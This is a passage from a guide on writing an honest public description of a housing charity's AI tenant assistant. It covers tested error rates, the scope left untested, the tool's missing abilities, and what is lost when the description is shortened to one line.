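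This approach is much less useful for an app like ChatGPT. When a product is meant to help with almost anything, readers learn very little from its stated purpose, and no set of tests will cover that purpose. The provider also has to describe particular abilities and failures. The charity can avoid much of this work because it has chosen a narrow purpose and connected few tools.

### The charity's new description

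The original draft was "Our assistant answers your questions about renting." Assuming that the charity has switched off photo uploads and rents a fixed version of the model, it could replace this with the following 122 words:

> This AI assistant helps tenants in England with common questions about renting. In November 2026 our advisers checked 600 of its answers. About 10 in every 100 answers about eviction were wrong, as were about 1 in every 100 of the rest. The true rate for eviction answers could be between 5 and 20 in every 100. A wrong answer can look like a right one. We haven't checked answers about homes outside England, answers in other languages, or anything else it can do. We test each new version before you see it. It can't open links, see your emails or court file, contact anyone or send reminders. We recommend ringing our advisers before you act on an answer about eviction.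 If we're closed, our eviction page has the steps to follow.

"Helps tenants in England with common questions" states the purpose the charity chose. "Helps" is a weaker claim than "answers", and "common" keeps the houseboat owner from assuming that the tool covers unusual cases.

The sentence about the advisers lets tenants see who did the checking, when, and how much they checked. The date matters because housing law and the model both change, and a tenant who reads the page two years later can see that the results are old.

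The eviction answers have their own error rate, reported with a range because it is based on only 60 answers. The other rate could be from about 0.5% to 2.4%, but including that range would not change what a tenant should do. Both figures hold only if the test questions were typical.

The warning "A wrong answer can look just like a right one" is for tenants who expect the assistant to sound unsure when it is wrong. It makes the same point as "AI can make mistakes" and includes the reason tenants may not notice a mistake.

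The charity tells tenants about two things it hasn't checked that could affect many of them. It then adds "anything else it can do" so that they don't take the description as a complete list. The charity can say this without knowing what else there is.

"We test each new version before you see it" is a promise about the charity's own conduct, and it becomes false if the charity skips a test.

The list of things the assistant can't do comes directly from the charity's list of tools. The model also draws on its training data, so it would be false to write "It uses only our advice pages" instead.

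The last two sentences tell tenants what to do. Without them, a tenant would learn that about one eviction answer in ten is wrong but have no way to check their own. The eviction page has to be correct, and clear enough for someone in a panic to follow when nobody is answering the phone.

The description doesn't name the provider or explain where the test questions came from or what counted as a wrong answer. It also leaves out that the advisers found no invented deadlines, which is good news but might reassure people too much. These details can go on a linked page, since ISO recommends keeping supplementary information separate.

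It also leaves out what happens to the messages tenants type, and that the charity is on their side in a dispute. Both could affect what tenants tell the assistant or how they take its answer, so they belong next to the chat box, along with the advice to give the date on the notice.

### A one-line version

Sometimes there is room for only one line, for example in a list of local services:

> This AI helps with common questions about renting in England. In our test, 1 in 10 of its answers about eviction were wrong, so we ask you to ring us before acting on one.

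This keeps the purpose, the worst result and the most important instruction. It omits the test date and the range, so the eviction figure looks more current and more exact than it is. It also omits the result for other subjects, so some tenants will assume that a tenth of the deposit answers are wrong too and ignore good advice, while others may assume that those answers are always right.

The line contains nothing about untested answers, so the only warning for a tenant in Wales is the word "England". It also leaves out what to do when the phone line is closed.

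The list of things the assistant can't do is probably the most dangerous thing to leave out. A tenant who wrongly doubts an answer about a deposit may waste a morning checking it, but one who waits for a reminder the assistant can't send could miss a hearing and lose their home. The charity should therefore use the one-line version only where it leads to the full description, and show people that description before they start typing.
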